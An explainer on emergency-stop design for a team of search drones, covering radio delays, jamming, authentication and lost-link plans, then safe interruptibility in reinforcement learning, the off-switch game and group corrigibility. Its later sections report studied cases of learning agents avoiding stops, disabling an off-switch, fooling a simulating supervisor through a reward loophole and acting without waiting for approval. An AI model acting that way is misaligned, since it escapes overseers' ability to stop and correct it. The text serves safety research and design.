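The designers may also want to let drones stop one another, since a drone's camera may pick up a power line before the operator notices it. But an adversary who captured a drone could then use it to stop the others. One compromise is to let each drone order its neighbours to hover for five seconds, at most once a minute. A captured drone could then keep its neighbours hovering for at most about 8 per cent of the time while the operator decides whether to exclude it.

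ISO calls the part of the machinery that a stop device controls the device's *span of control*. In a factory, this often covers more than one machine. A worker who teaches a robot arm its movements holds an enabling device, a switch that permits motion only in its middle position. According to OSHA, letting go of the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot and any associated equipment that may present a hazard. For the drones, the equivalent span would include drone 3 and every drone that might hit it while it brakes.

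Stopping all eight drones drains eight batteries and may require eight clear landing sites. It also ends the search, so an operator may hesitate to press the button. Stopping one drone need not be more dangerous than stopping them all. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) examines both cases for robots with a fixed order of priority. The robots avoid collisions when all of them brake together. They also avoid collisions when one brakes and the others follow the control law, provided the others know where the braking robot is.

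### Telling the other drones in time

Suppose the drones are flying to their sectors in a line, 10 metres apart, at 15 m/s. The operator stops the whole line. If all the drones brake equally hard at the same moment, the gaps stay at 10 metres. If one drone starts braking τ seconds after the drone in front, it flies on at full speed for that time and then needs the same braking distance, so the gap shrinks by

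15 × τ metres,

however hard the drones brake. A follower that learns of the stop 0.3 seconds late loses 4.5 metres and stops 5.5 metres behind its neighbour. One that learns of it a full second late needs 15 metres and has 10, so it collides. With braking at 5 m/s², the collision comes 2.5 seconds after the drone in front began to brake, and the follower is still flying 5 m/s faster. The longest delay the line can tolerate is two-thirds of a second, and less once the designers allow for gusts of wind.

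Assuming equal braking is also optimistic. If the drone in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower at 5 m/s², the follower needs another 3.75 metres to stop, and a 0.3-second delay then leaves a gap of 1.75 metres.

Only the delay relative to the drone in front matters. If the rear drone brakes first and each drone ahead of it brakes 0.3 seconds later, the gaps grow. But in a line of eight, the front drone flies on for 2.1 seconds, or 31.5 metres, before braking, which is dangerous if the hazard lies ahead of it.

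If the operator stops only drone 3, the drone behind it receives no order and has to learn of the stop from a message or its own sensors. The surest protection is to keep enough distance from the start. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) works out, for lines of road vehicles, which gaps and speeds let a follower avoid a collision even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. A follower outside this *safe set* is already unsafe before anyone brakes. A drone flying at 15 m/s that needs a second to react travels 15 metres before it starts to brake, so a 10-metre gap is too short and a 20-metre gap leaves 5 metres to spare.

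Radio can shorten the reaction time, but safety should not depend on every message arriving. *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (2023) proves that road vehicles can safely change how hard they may brake, even if messages arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all. Each message carries a time stamp so that vehicles can discard outdated ones. A follower also always assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as it actually can. If a message is lost, the follower may therefore be too cautious, but it won't follow too closely.

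Messages can also expire before they arrive. In the flight tests in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), each robot broadcast the region it could reach within a set time, so that the others could check for possible collisions. If that time is too short for the radio delay, most of these messages may expire in transit, making the check useless. At 15 m/s, extending the time from one second to three increases the region's radius from 15 metres to 45, which causes more false alarms. The right setting depends on how often cheap radios delay or lose messages, which is hard to predict without flight data.

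A failure between two drones may also spread along the line. Liu, Somarakis and Motee (2021), in *Risk of Cascading Failures in Time-Delayed Vehicle Platooning*, derive formulas for how time delay, noise and network layout affect this risk. Designers can test layouts in a simulator, but one that checks positions only at intervals may miss the moment when two vehicles are closest. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) guarantees a limit on the error in the gap between vehicles throughout each interval, including during emergency braking with lost messages.

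### Why nobody can be certain that every drone knows

Suppose the operator sends a stop command to 50 agents, and each receives it with probability 0.99. If messages are lost independently, the probability that all 50 agents receive the command is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so in roughly four stops out of ten at least one agent carries on.

Repeating the stop command makes it more likely to reach every drone if the attempts fail independently. If each attempt has a 1% chance of missing a given drone, three independent attempts all miss it with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the probability that at least one of the 50 drones misses all three is about one in 20,000. But if a hill or a jammer blocks the radio for five seconds, three attempts within one second all fail. Sending the order by different routes, such as another frequency or a relay through a neighbouring drone, offers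 more protection than repeating it on the same route.

The drones can acknowledge the order, and the operator can repeat it to those that did not reply. But no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can assure every drone that the others will stop too. Suppose drones 1 and 2 carry a heavy camera together and will drop it if only one lands. Drone 1 receives the stop order and passes it on. Drone 2 replies, but it cannot detect whether the reply arrived, so it cannot rely on drone 1 to land. Drone 1 can confirm the reply, but it cannot detect whether the confirmation arrived.

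Sending more messages doesn't help. Suppose an exchange always makes both drones land together, even if some messages get lost. The drone that sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, so that drone must land either way. The other drone must then land whether or not it receives the message, which makes the message unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and so on, until drone 2 has to land without ever having heard of the stop. Computer scientists call this the *coordinated attack problem*, after two generals who can win only if they attack together.

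Designers can limit how long the drones disagree. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (2014) gives the example of three vehicles driving in a close line. The second stops receiving messages from the third, assumes it is now the last in the line, and carries on in a formation that may no longer be safe. The paper's algorithm limits the disagreement to one round of messages. In the next round, the other two vehicles learn that at least one vehicle has a communication failure. If a round takes 0.2 seconds, drones flying at 15 m/s need 3 metres of extra space to allow for the distance they travel while they disagree.

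### When someone jams or forges the stop

A stop command can fail without any adversary. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that left radio range just before the STOP command reached it, so its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received. The researchers used a button that the operator had to hold down for the robot to move, and a *watchdog*, a timer that halts a machine when a regular signal stops arriving.

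With a watchdog, a robot's permission to move expires unless a signal keeps renewing it. In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) built a remote emergency stop of this kind for a tracked rescue robot. A handheld unit sends the state of the stop button 20 times a second over two short-range radio links and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower radio link. If the robot receives nothing on any of the three links for 300 milliseconds, it cuts the power to its motors.

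Fabian and colleagues switched the system 1,000 times in each of five settings. The average delay was 8 milliseconds with a clear view at 12 metres, 33 through a stone wall, and 249 with only LoRa working. The longest delay was 268 milliseconds. They timed how quickly the power came back after they released the stop, because leftover voltage would have distorted a measurement of the cut. The figures therefore include the delay from the radio and electronics but not the time the robot takes to stop moving. The system's range was about 20 metres with obstructions and over 70 without, far too short for the eight-drone search.

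In 300 milliseconds of silence, the rescue robot travels 45 centimetres at top speed, and a drone at 15 m/s travels 4.5 metres. Such a short limit can also cause unwanted stops, especially in a team. Suppose each drone receives a signal 20 times a second over a single link that randomly loses one message in ten. Six losses in a row, enough for 300 milliseconds of silence, will stop a given drone about once every 15 hours. In a team of eight, a drone will stop about every two hours, and in a team of 50, about three times an hour.

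An adversary can exploit this limit. If the drones halt when the permission signal fails, a jammer can halt the whole team, but if they carry on, it can block the operator's stop command and keep drone 3 flying towards the village. A drone cannot detect whether a jammer, a hill or a flat battery in the operator's transmitter caused the silence, so no rule based on silence alone can always be right.

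Three measures help with different parts of the problem:

| | The adversary forges a command | The adversary jams the radio |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentication alone** | The drone rejects it | The stop does not arrive |
| **Expiring permission alone** | The drone obeys it, and forged permissions can keep it flying | The drone stops when its permission runs out |
| **Lost-link plan alone** | The drone obeys it | The drone carries out its plan |

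With *authentication*, the operator's unit uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the drone checks the code before obeying. A number or time in each message lets the drone reject a genuine command that an adversary has recorded and sent again. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard for wireless machine controls, grades protection against jamming separately from protection against replayed commands. It covers links between an operator's controls and a machine, but not links between other parts of machines, so a stop command that one drone relays to another would probably fall outside it.

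Authentication can also block a legitimate stop if the operator's key fails. An expiring permission covers this case, because the drone stops when the permission runs out, even without a valid stop command. Each drone should have its own key, because otherwise an adversary who captures one drone can forge commands to all the others.

The designers then have to choose how long a permission lasts. A drone with 60 seconds left can fly 900 metres, almost four cells of the map, while one with 10 seconds left can fly 150. The limit can depend on the place. Near the village, it might be two seconds, so that a jammer cannot keep a drone flying there for long. Over empty woodland, it might be a minute, so that a brief burst of jamming has no effect. A jammer can still clear the drones from the edge of the village, but that is less harmful than keeping them flying there.

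A *lost-link plan* specifies what a drone does when it loses its signal. In *Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (2017), a robot keeps executing its last command for as long as a calculation shows this to be safe, and then stops. In a test with four small robots patrolling a U-shaped corridor, one lost its link at 9 seconds, continued until 14 seconds and stopped. After another failure at 28 seconds, the link returned before the safe period ended, and the robot kept moving. The calculated limit makes this behaviour useful, whereas it was dangerous for the robot in the public space because nothing limited how long the last command ran.

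A team can also make room for a robot that has lost its communication link. In *Coordinating Large-Scale Robot Networks with Motion and Communication Uncertainties for Logistics Applications* (2019), such a robot follows its planned path for at most K steps and then stops. A central planner closes the area the robot might reach and orders any other robots inside to stop. On the drones' map, a drone that may fly in any direction for three steps could be in any of 25 cells, a fifth of the map. If it must keep to a known path, it can be in only four, which leaves more of the map open to the other drones.

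These designs handle interrupted links, but not a jammer that silences every drone at once. The planner could then no longer order other drones out of the way, so each drone needs a plan that is safe without any messages, such as landing at a surveyed spot without leaving its sector. To follow that plan, the drone must know where it is. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists jamming and false sensor signals among the causes of navigation failure. A drone that can no longer trust its position may have to descend where it is and use its camera to avoid obstacles.

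### Taking over the stopped drone's task

Suppose the operator stops drone 3 after it has searched ten of its 16 cells. As the village example showed, letting drone 4 automatically take over the other six, as if drone 3 had broken down, could defeat the stop. A stop order should therefore specify what happens to the task and which cells it closes to every drone.

If the operator stopped drone 3 because its battery was failing, the other drones can finish its work. If the operator stopped it because of the village, the nearby cells should stay closed until the operator reopens them. When the order gives no reason, or drone 3 loses contact, the safest default is to leave its cells closed. This slows the search and lets a jammer close cells, but only those of the drones it silences.

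Drone 4 should not enter the cells as soon as the operator releases them. If drone 3's permission lasts up to 10 seconds, landing takes 20, and the drones' clocks can differ by one second, drone 4 has to wait 31 seconds after the last valid permission. If it enters earlier, it might meet drone 3 while drone 3 is still landing. If the lost-link plan has drone 3 hover first, drone 4 has to wait that much longer.

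The team also has to divide up drone 3's six remaining cells. If drone 4 takes them all, it has 22 to search, and the whole mission takes longer. If six drones take one each, none has more than 17, but some have to cross other sectors to get there. The ten cells that drone 3 has already searched may also need a second search. If the operator stopped it because of a faulty camera, another drone should search every cell it covered after the fault began.

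When the operator resets drone 3, it should stay on the ground until it receives a new assignment, because another drone may already be flying through its old cells.

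## Training agents that do not learn to avoid or exploit interruptions

A stop command that works perfectly can still teach a learning drone to avoid whatever led to the stop. After repeated stops near the village, drone 3 might learn to stay away, which seems harmless, or to approach from behind a hill that blocks the operator's radio. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for ways to train an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

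In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, the outdoor job is worth 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner still prefers the outdoor job and only wanted to keep the robot dry.

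### Overriding the agent's choice

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in the world around it. Their *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- an initiation function I, which in the simplest case is 1 when the operator has pressed the button and 0 otherwise;
- an interruption policy π_INT, such as "hover", which replaces the agent's own policy π;
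- a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent follows the interruption policy once the operator has pressed the button.

The agent then acts according to the mixture

θ · I · π_INT + (1 − θ · I) · π.

When the operator stops drone 3 at the edge of the village, the training program records the hovering as if the drone's own policy had selected it.

The probability θ that the drone obeys a stop command starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training. If θ were 1 from the start and the operator always stopped the drone at the same place, the drone would never find out what lies beyond that place and might never learn the best policy. Disregarding some stop commands early in training is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real drone it would violate the rule that an emergency stop overrides everything else.

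An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any initiation function and interruption policy, there is a way to raise θ to 1 that still lets the agent's own policy become as good as the best policy for an agent that nobody will interrupt again. This definition concerns the limit of endless training, so it doesn't measure how far interruptions have distorted a policy after, say, a week of training.

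The definition also assumes that the reward describes the task correctly. A safely interruptible drone learns nothing from being stopped at the village, so it will fly there again tomorrow. To prevent this, the engineers have to add a penalty or a constraint.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the entry for that step part of the way towards a new estimate. With r for the reward just received, s′ for the next state and γ for the discount on later rewards, the new estimates are:

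- Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), which uses the best action available next;
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose drone 3 can take a short route past the village or a longer one worth 8 points. At the edge of the village, flying on is worth 10 points and hovering is worth 4. The operator makes the drone hover there half the time. Ignoring discounting and random exploration, Q-learning assigns the short route a value of 10, so the drone keeps using it. Sarsa averages 10 and 4 and assigns the short route a value of 7, so the drone switches to the longer one and learns to avoid the place where the operator stops it.

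Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When the program updates the table, it draws a′ from the agent's own policy, even if the operator made the agent take a different action. This restores the short route's value to 10.

Their proof for Q-learning assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that rewards are bounded. The size of the updates must shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, even as it chooses actions at random less and less.

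The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on whether the update looks ahead to the action that the agent would choose or to the one that will really happen. Q-learning is also *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy* and learns about the policy it follows, but this distinction doesn't predict the outcome. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that a version of Sarsa much like the repaired one is on-policy and still reaches the same result as Q-learning. The paper also extends the Q-learning result from interruptions to any rule that changes an agent's actions.

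In one of their experiments, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulator and doing it for real. Both versions had a loophole worth one extra point. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its policy and, on seeing it use the loophole, aborted the task at a cost of 3 points. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, with the same result every time:

| | Task chosen | Uses the loophole in simulation | Uses the loophole for real |
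|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning and repaired Sarsa** | Real | Yes | Yes, but the supervisor aborts |
| **Standard Sarsa** | Simulated | Yes | Would, but avoids the real task |
| **Evolution strategies** | Real | No | Yes |

Evolution strategies, which adjust a policy using only its total score, found the policy that fooled the supervisor. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa scored worst, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are preferable because they leave the flaw in the reward visible.

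However, an agent that disregards overrides also disregards damage to itself. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa drank it because they valued later moves as if they would still be in control. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can often avoid this by choosing which action to record. The program should record the action the drone performed when it is stopped, but the action it attempted when a rotor is damaged, so that the agent treats the damage as part of its environment.

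This choice matters for neural networks too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two neural-network agents in a small maze. Each agent had to pass through a cell that stopped it half the time, but it could first take a detour to press a button that disabled the stop. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but this result required the researchers to change the program so that it recorded the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed. They had also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that looks several steps ahead, because it makes the learning partly on-policy. An engineer therefore can't assume that an off-the-shelf version of Rainbow is safely interruptible just because Q-learning is.

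### Two cars on a narrow road

With several learners, it isn't enough to give each one a safe algorithm. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with two self-driving cars. Adam's car is in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, while Bob never interrupts his car. But when Bob's car is close behind, Adam doesn't brake because he fears a collision.

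Suppose Bob's car earns 10 points a minute at full speed, an average of 6 when Adam keeps braking, and 2 points less when it follows too closely. Adam stops braking when Bob's car tailgates him, so tailgating earns 8 points a minute and keeping a distance earns 6. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. When Adam later needs to slow down because of snow, his brake still works, but he doesn't dare use it with Bob's car so close behind.

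Bob's car learned this from interruptions to Adam's car, since Bob never interrupted anything. The same would happen if Adam braked maliciously to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues want a guarantee that covers both cases.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not carry over, because it compares the agent's policy with the best one. In a team, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and there is often no guarantee that several agents learning at once will settle on anything. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that interruptions leave the learning process itself unchanged. Their definition of *dynamic safe interruptibility* has two parts:

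1. Exploration continues. There is a way for θ to rise to 1 such that the agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
2. Updates do not depend on interruptions. Given all the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new table is the same whatever the value of θ.

In symbols, the second part requires, for every agent *i* in a team of *m*,

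P(new Qᵢ | Q₁, …, Q_m, s, a, θ) = P(new Qᵢ | Q₁, …, Q_m, s, a).

This covers only what an agent learns from a given step. Interruptions can still change which steps occur and how often. El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that when a game has several equilibria, as the wood-and-field search does, interruptions may push the team towards one of them.

### What each agent can see

Whether a team has the property depends largely on what its members observe. A *joint-action learner* sees what every agent did and keeps a value for each combination of the agents' actions, while an *independent learner* keeps values only for its own actions. In the eight-drone search, a joint-action learner needs 390,625 values per state and an independent learner needs five, so engineers often use independent learners.

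El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners are dynamically safely interruptible if they explore enough and use a *neutral* update rule. A rule is neutral if its formula doesn't contain θ and nothing in the recorded step depends on θ once the state, the joint action and the tables are fixed. Q-learning is neutral, but standard Sarsa isn't, because its record includes the next action, which the operator may have imposed.

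The proof relies on the state and the joint action determining the probability of each reward and each next state. An interruption changes how often a joint action occurs without changing these probabilities. Bob's car would keep one value for "Adam brakes and I keep my distance" and another for "Adam drives on and I keep my distance". Frequent braking would update the first value more often without changing the second.

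An independent learner mixes the two together. El Mhamdi and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which agents *a* and *b* each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if their choices match. An interruption forces *a* to play 0 and *b* to play 1. Suppose *b*'s table currently favours 1, and *a* has just played 0. Agent *a* gets its point only if *b* also plays 0. For that to happen, *b* must escape interruption, which has probability 1 − θ. It must then choose at random instead of following its table, which has probability ε, and the random choice must be 0, which has probability one half. The chance of a reward is therefore

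(ε / 2) · (1 − θ).

With ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.05 when θ is 0 and 0.005 when θ is 0.9. Agent *a* has played the same action against the same partner with the same table, but its chance of a reward has fallen to a tenth of what it was. It cannot attribute the drop to interruptions, so it lowers the value of playing 0.

The damage from interruptions can continue after they stop. In the earlier example, two drones score 10 points together in the wood, 4 together in the field and 0 apart. Suppose drone 2 would choose the wood 80 per cent of the time, but nine times out of ten the operator sends it to the field. For drone 1, the wood is now worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 points, and the field is worth (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) × 4 = 3.68. Without the interruptions, the wood would have been worth 8 points and the field 0.8. Drone 1 learns to go to the field, and drone 2 then learns to join it there.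 When the operator stops interfering, neither drone gains by leaving alone, so they keep scoring 4 instead of 10.

### Discarding the interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix the problem for independent learners by adding a signal. At the end of each step, before any agent updates its table, every agent receives a signal indicating whether the operator interrupted any of them during that step. If so, they all discard the step. In the matching game, this leaves only the steps in which *b* followed its own policy, and *a*'s chance of a reward returns to 0.05. With this signal, a neutral rule and enough exploration, independent learners also have the property.

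Engineers have to discard records carefully, because removing interrupted episodes can introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong had already warned. Suppose one eastward flight in five drifts over the village, the operator reacts each time, and the engineers delete every step that ended over the village. In the remaining records, flying east never leads to the village, so the drone learns that flying east is perfectly safe.

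In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, an interruption can depend on the situation before the action but not on the action's outcome. Discarding interrupted flights therefore removes the same proportion of drifting and straight flights, and one in five of the remaining flights still drifts. In practice, engineers should mark the steps in which the operator's command replaced the drone's action, and keep the step that made the operator react.

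Discarding also wastes data, especially in large teams. If the operator interrupts each drone in 10 per cent of steps, independently of the others, a team of eight keeps 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, of its steps, and a team of 50 keeps about half a per cent.

The signal must also be reliable. Suppose the operator interrupts *b* in 90 steps out of 100 and *a* misses one signal in twenty. Agent *a* then learns from the 10 uninterrupted steps and from 4.5 interrupted ones that it should have discarded, so it estimates its chance of a reward at 0.034 instead of 0.05. A simulator can deliver the signal every time, but drones that learn in flight would all have to receive it at every step, over the same radio links that can lose a stop command.

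### The price in exploration

The first part of the definition is hard for a team to satisfy. In some joint actions, every agent takes an action that it does not currently favour and that an interruption would not produce. The team can try one of these only if all *m* agents explore in the same step and none obeys an interruption. When the operator tries to interrupt every agent, the probability of this is εᵐ(1 − θ)ᵐ, and the agents must then happen to pick that particular joint action. With eight drones, ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, the probability is 10⁻¹⁶ even before accounting for that choice.

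The agents will keep trying every joint action for ever only if these probabilities add up to infinity over all visits to a state. A probability that falls like 1/n, where n is the number of visits, is large enough because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but 1/n² is too small because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 2.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose setting ε to a constant divided by the *m*-th root of *n*, where *m* is the number of agents and *n* is the number of visits to a state, and having 1 − θ fall in the same way. If the constant is 1, ε falls to 0.1 after 10 visits with one agent and after 100 million visits with eight.

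Even these figures seem too low, because the proof contains a slip. With this schedule, εᵐ and (1 − θ)ᵐ each fall like 1/n, so their product falls like 1/n², not the 1/n stated in the proof. Taking the 2*m*-th root instead repairs the argument. For a single agent, this gives the square root, the schedule that Orseau and Armstrong proved sufficient.

| Visits to one state before ε reaches 0.1 | 1 agent | 2 agents | 8 agents |
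|---|---|---|---|
| **As published (*m*-th root)** | 10 | 100 | 10⁸ |
| **Corrected (2*m*-th root)** | 100 | 10⁴ | 10¹⁶ |

At a billion visits per second, 10¹⁶ visits to one state would take almost four months. The slip does not affect a second schedule in the same theorem, in which ε is a constant divided by the logarithm of the time. With a constant of 1, and regardless of the number of agents, ε falls to 0.1 after about 22,000 steps but reaches 0.05 only after 485 million.

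El Mhamdi and colleagues describe their schedules as a worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and expect faster schedules to be enough in practice. If the operator interrupts each of eight drones in 1 per cent of steps, all eight run uninterrupted in 92 per cent of steps, and the interruptions hardly slow exploration. Exploration is still slowed by the need for all eight drones to explore at the same moment, but this would be true even without an operator.

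### Neural networks and real drones

The theorems assume that every agent sees the full state, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agents can return from any state to any other. A real search breaks all three assumptions because each drone sees only part of the map, positions and speeds vary continuously, and a drone that has crashed into a roof cannot fly again.

Partial observation undermines the argument for discarding interrupted flights. Suppose the operator has a wind gauge and the drones do not. One flight in five meets a gust that would carry it over the village, and the operator interrupts three out of four of these flights and none of the others. Out of 100 flights, the drones keep records of 80 calm ones and 5 gusty ones. They learn that about 6 per cent of flights drift over the village, when 20 per cent would without interruption. The operator made no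 mistake and the signal worked every time. The estimate is biased because the operator reacted to something missing from the drones' records, and operators are most useful when they have such information.

Neural networks cause a different problem because each update also shifts the estimates for similar situations, whereas an update to a table changes only one entry. How often interruptions push the agents into certain situations therefore affects what the network learns, even if each single update is neutral. El Mhamdi and colleagues left networks to future work but warned that they might overfit to such situations. They suggested that a network learning from stored experience should more often use steps from long after the last interruption. Centralised training may help, because a training program that takes the full state and the joint action from a simulator is much like a joint-action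 learner, though the theorem doesn't cover its networks.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a different repair, in which the interrupted agent receives simulated observations and rewards so that it learns as if it were still working. The paper argues against only switching off learning during a stop, because the agent still collects less total reward if the stop ends the trial. In a team, however, the other seven drones would still see drone 3's real position unless the engineers simulated those drones' observations too.

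The guarantee can also conflict with other safety aims. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) adds an adversary alongside the agent and the operator, and allows the agent to perceive its surroundings imperfectly. It finds a trade-off between the probability that the agent follows the best policy in the limit and the probability that it escapes a dangerous situation the adversary creates.

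There is very little direct evidence on teams. El Mhamdi and colleagues support their theorems with proofs, not experiments, and few, if any, published studies test dynamic safe interruptibility in teams with neural networks. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) applies the idea of interruptibility to language models that work together, but its interruptions are remarks from another participant, which the agent has to judge as helpful or not. An assessor should therefore treat the theorems as guidance for designing the training, not as evidence that a particular team of drones has dynamic safe interruptibility. The property also wouldn't make the drones corrigible, because an agent can have reasons to resist a stop that it didn't learn from being interrupted.

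### Handing control back

The simplest way to keep stops from affecting what drones learn is to finish training before anyone stops them. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent can first learn the best policy without interruptions and only then become interruptible. If the engineers freeze the policies before take-off, stops in the field can't change them, but the drones can't adapt to anything else either.

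A frozen policy may still act differently after an interruption if it has a memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. One simulated drone had to cross a 20-by-20-metre area with ten other moving aircraft. Its neural network kept a running memory of its observations because information about the traffic and its destination was often missing or out of date. Another controller sometimes took over the steering for a second or two, and the researchers compared each flight with an otherwise identical one without the takeover.

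After the drone regained control, it collided in 15 per cent of the pairs in which the uninterrupted flight did not. Its new position was only part of the reason, since collisions also rose when the researchers put the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted drone. Erasing the memory at the end of the takeover made matters worse, because the drone also lost useful information. A single takeover of 20 steps caused 48 per cent of otherwise successful missions to fail, compared with about 30 per cent for four takeovers of five steps each.

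As a remedy, Conrad and colleagues give the network two extra inputs: whether another controller has just overridden it, and what it would have done itself. The best of their three designs cut the collisions by 74 per cent without making uninterrupted flights worse. In 40 flights per design with a human operator, about 65 per cent of otherwise successful missions failed with the ordinary network, compared with 21 to 25 per cent with the new ones. They caution that the simulation was two-dimensional and that only one person took part.

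Unlike El Mhamdi and colleagues, they kept the interrupted steps in training, because the network's memory has to learn how to handle them. They only prevented those steps from directly rewarding or penalising actions that the drone had proposed but not carried out. The critic, which predicts future reward, still learned from everything that happened, including the takeovers. This resembles standard Sarsa and could lower the value of actions that tend to lead to a takeover. The drone could not avoid the training takeovers in the experiment because they came at random times, but it could avoid takeovers by an operator who always steps in near the village.

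## Checking that the team as a whole accepts being stopped

Even if Drone 3 has learned nothing from earlier stops, it may still have a reason to resist the next one. If it is almost sure that the vehicle is behind the last house in the village, it can calculate that stopping now would lose the team 100 points. A *corrigible* agent accepts correction or shutdown from the people with authority over it, even in that situation. Whether an agent working alone accepts being stopped depends on its goals and how far it trusts the operator's judgement. In a team, it also depends on what the agent expects its teammates to do.

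### Act, wait or switch off

The standard model is the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can carry out an action immediately, propose it and wait for a human to approve or block it, or switch itself off. The action is worth *u* to both the human and the agent, and being off is worth 0. The human knows *u*, but the agent has only a belief about it.

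Suppose drone 3 plans to take a short cut along the edge of the village. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the short cut is worth +10 to the operator and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the operator always judges correctly, waiting for the operator's decision is worth 6 on average, because the operator approves the short cut when it is worth +10 and blocks it, for a value of 0, when it is worth −10.

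Real operators make mistakes. If this one errs 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 4. At 40 per cent, it is worth 2, the same as acting. When a right action gains as much as a wrong one loses, the drone waits only if it estimates that it is at least as likely to be wrong as the operator. A drone that is 95 per cent sure its action is right won't wait for an operator who errs 10 per cent of the time.

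Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for an agent whose belief about *u* follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 2 in 88 per cent of cases and one worth −2 in 12 per cent. The agent then waits exactly when

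|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 4/2 = 2. An agent that expects the action to be worth 1.5 waits. If it expects 3, it acts without asking, and if it expects −3, it switches itself off without asking.

The proof starts with positive μ, where switching off is worse than acting, so only acting and waiting matter. They differ only when the human blocks the action, so the advantage of waiting is the average of −u / (e^(u/β) + 1). This fraction equals −e^(−u/2β) · u / (e^(u/2β) + e^(−u/2β)). Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−u/2β) gives, apart from a constant, the same curve with its centre moved down by σ²/2β. The remaining factor takes opposite values at u and −u, so the advantage is zero when the moved curve is centred on zero, which happens when μ = σ²/2β. The mirror image of this argument covers negative μ.

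The threshold is proportional to σ squared, so halving the agent's uncertainty cuts the threshold to a quarter. Suppose drone 3 expects the short cut to be worth 1.5, and a better map then lowers σ from 2 to 1 without changing that estimate. The threshold falls from 2 to 0.5, which is below the estimate, so the drone stops asking. Corrigibility that rests on uncertainty can therefore weaken as an agent learns, and an assessor who tested the drone in its first week would need to test it again later.

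The model also leaves out the operator's response time. In the first example, with an operator who is wrong one time in five, waiting scores 2 points more than acting. If the vehicle might drive off while the operator decides, and this lowers the expected score for waiting by more than 2 points, the drone has an incentive not to ask.

### When corrigible agents stop waiting

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents, each of which chooses at the same moment whether to act, wait or switch off. One human oversees them all. Every outcome has the same true value for everyone, but the agents may hold different beliefs about it. An agent is *individually corrigible* if it prefers waiting, or is indifferent, when all the others are off. *Group corrigibility* has two requirements:

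1. All agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium.
2. In every Nash equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice, no agent would do better by acting or switching off than by waiting.

A team fails the second requirement if there is any equilibrium in which its members act without approval, even if waiting for approval is also an equilibrium.

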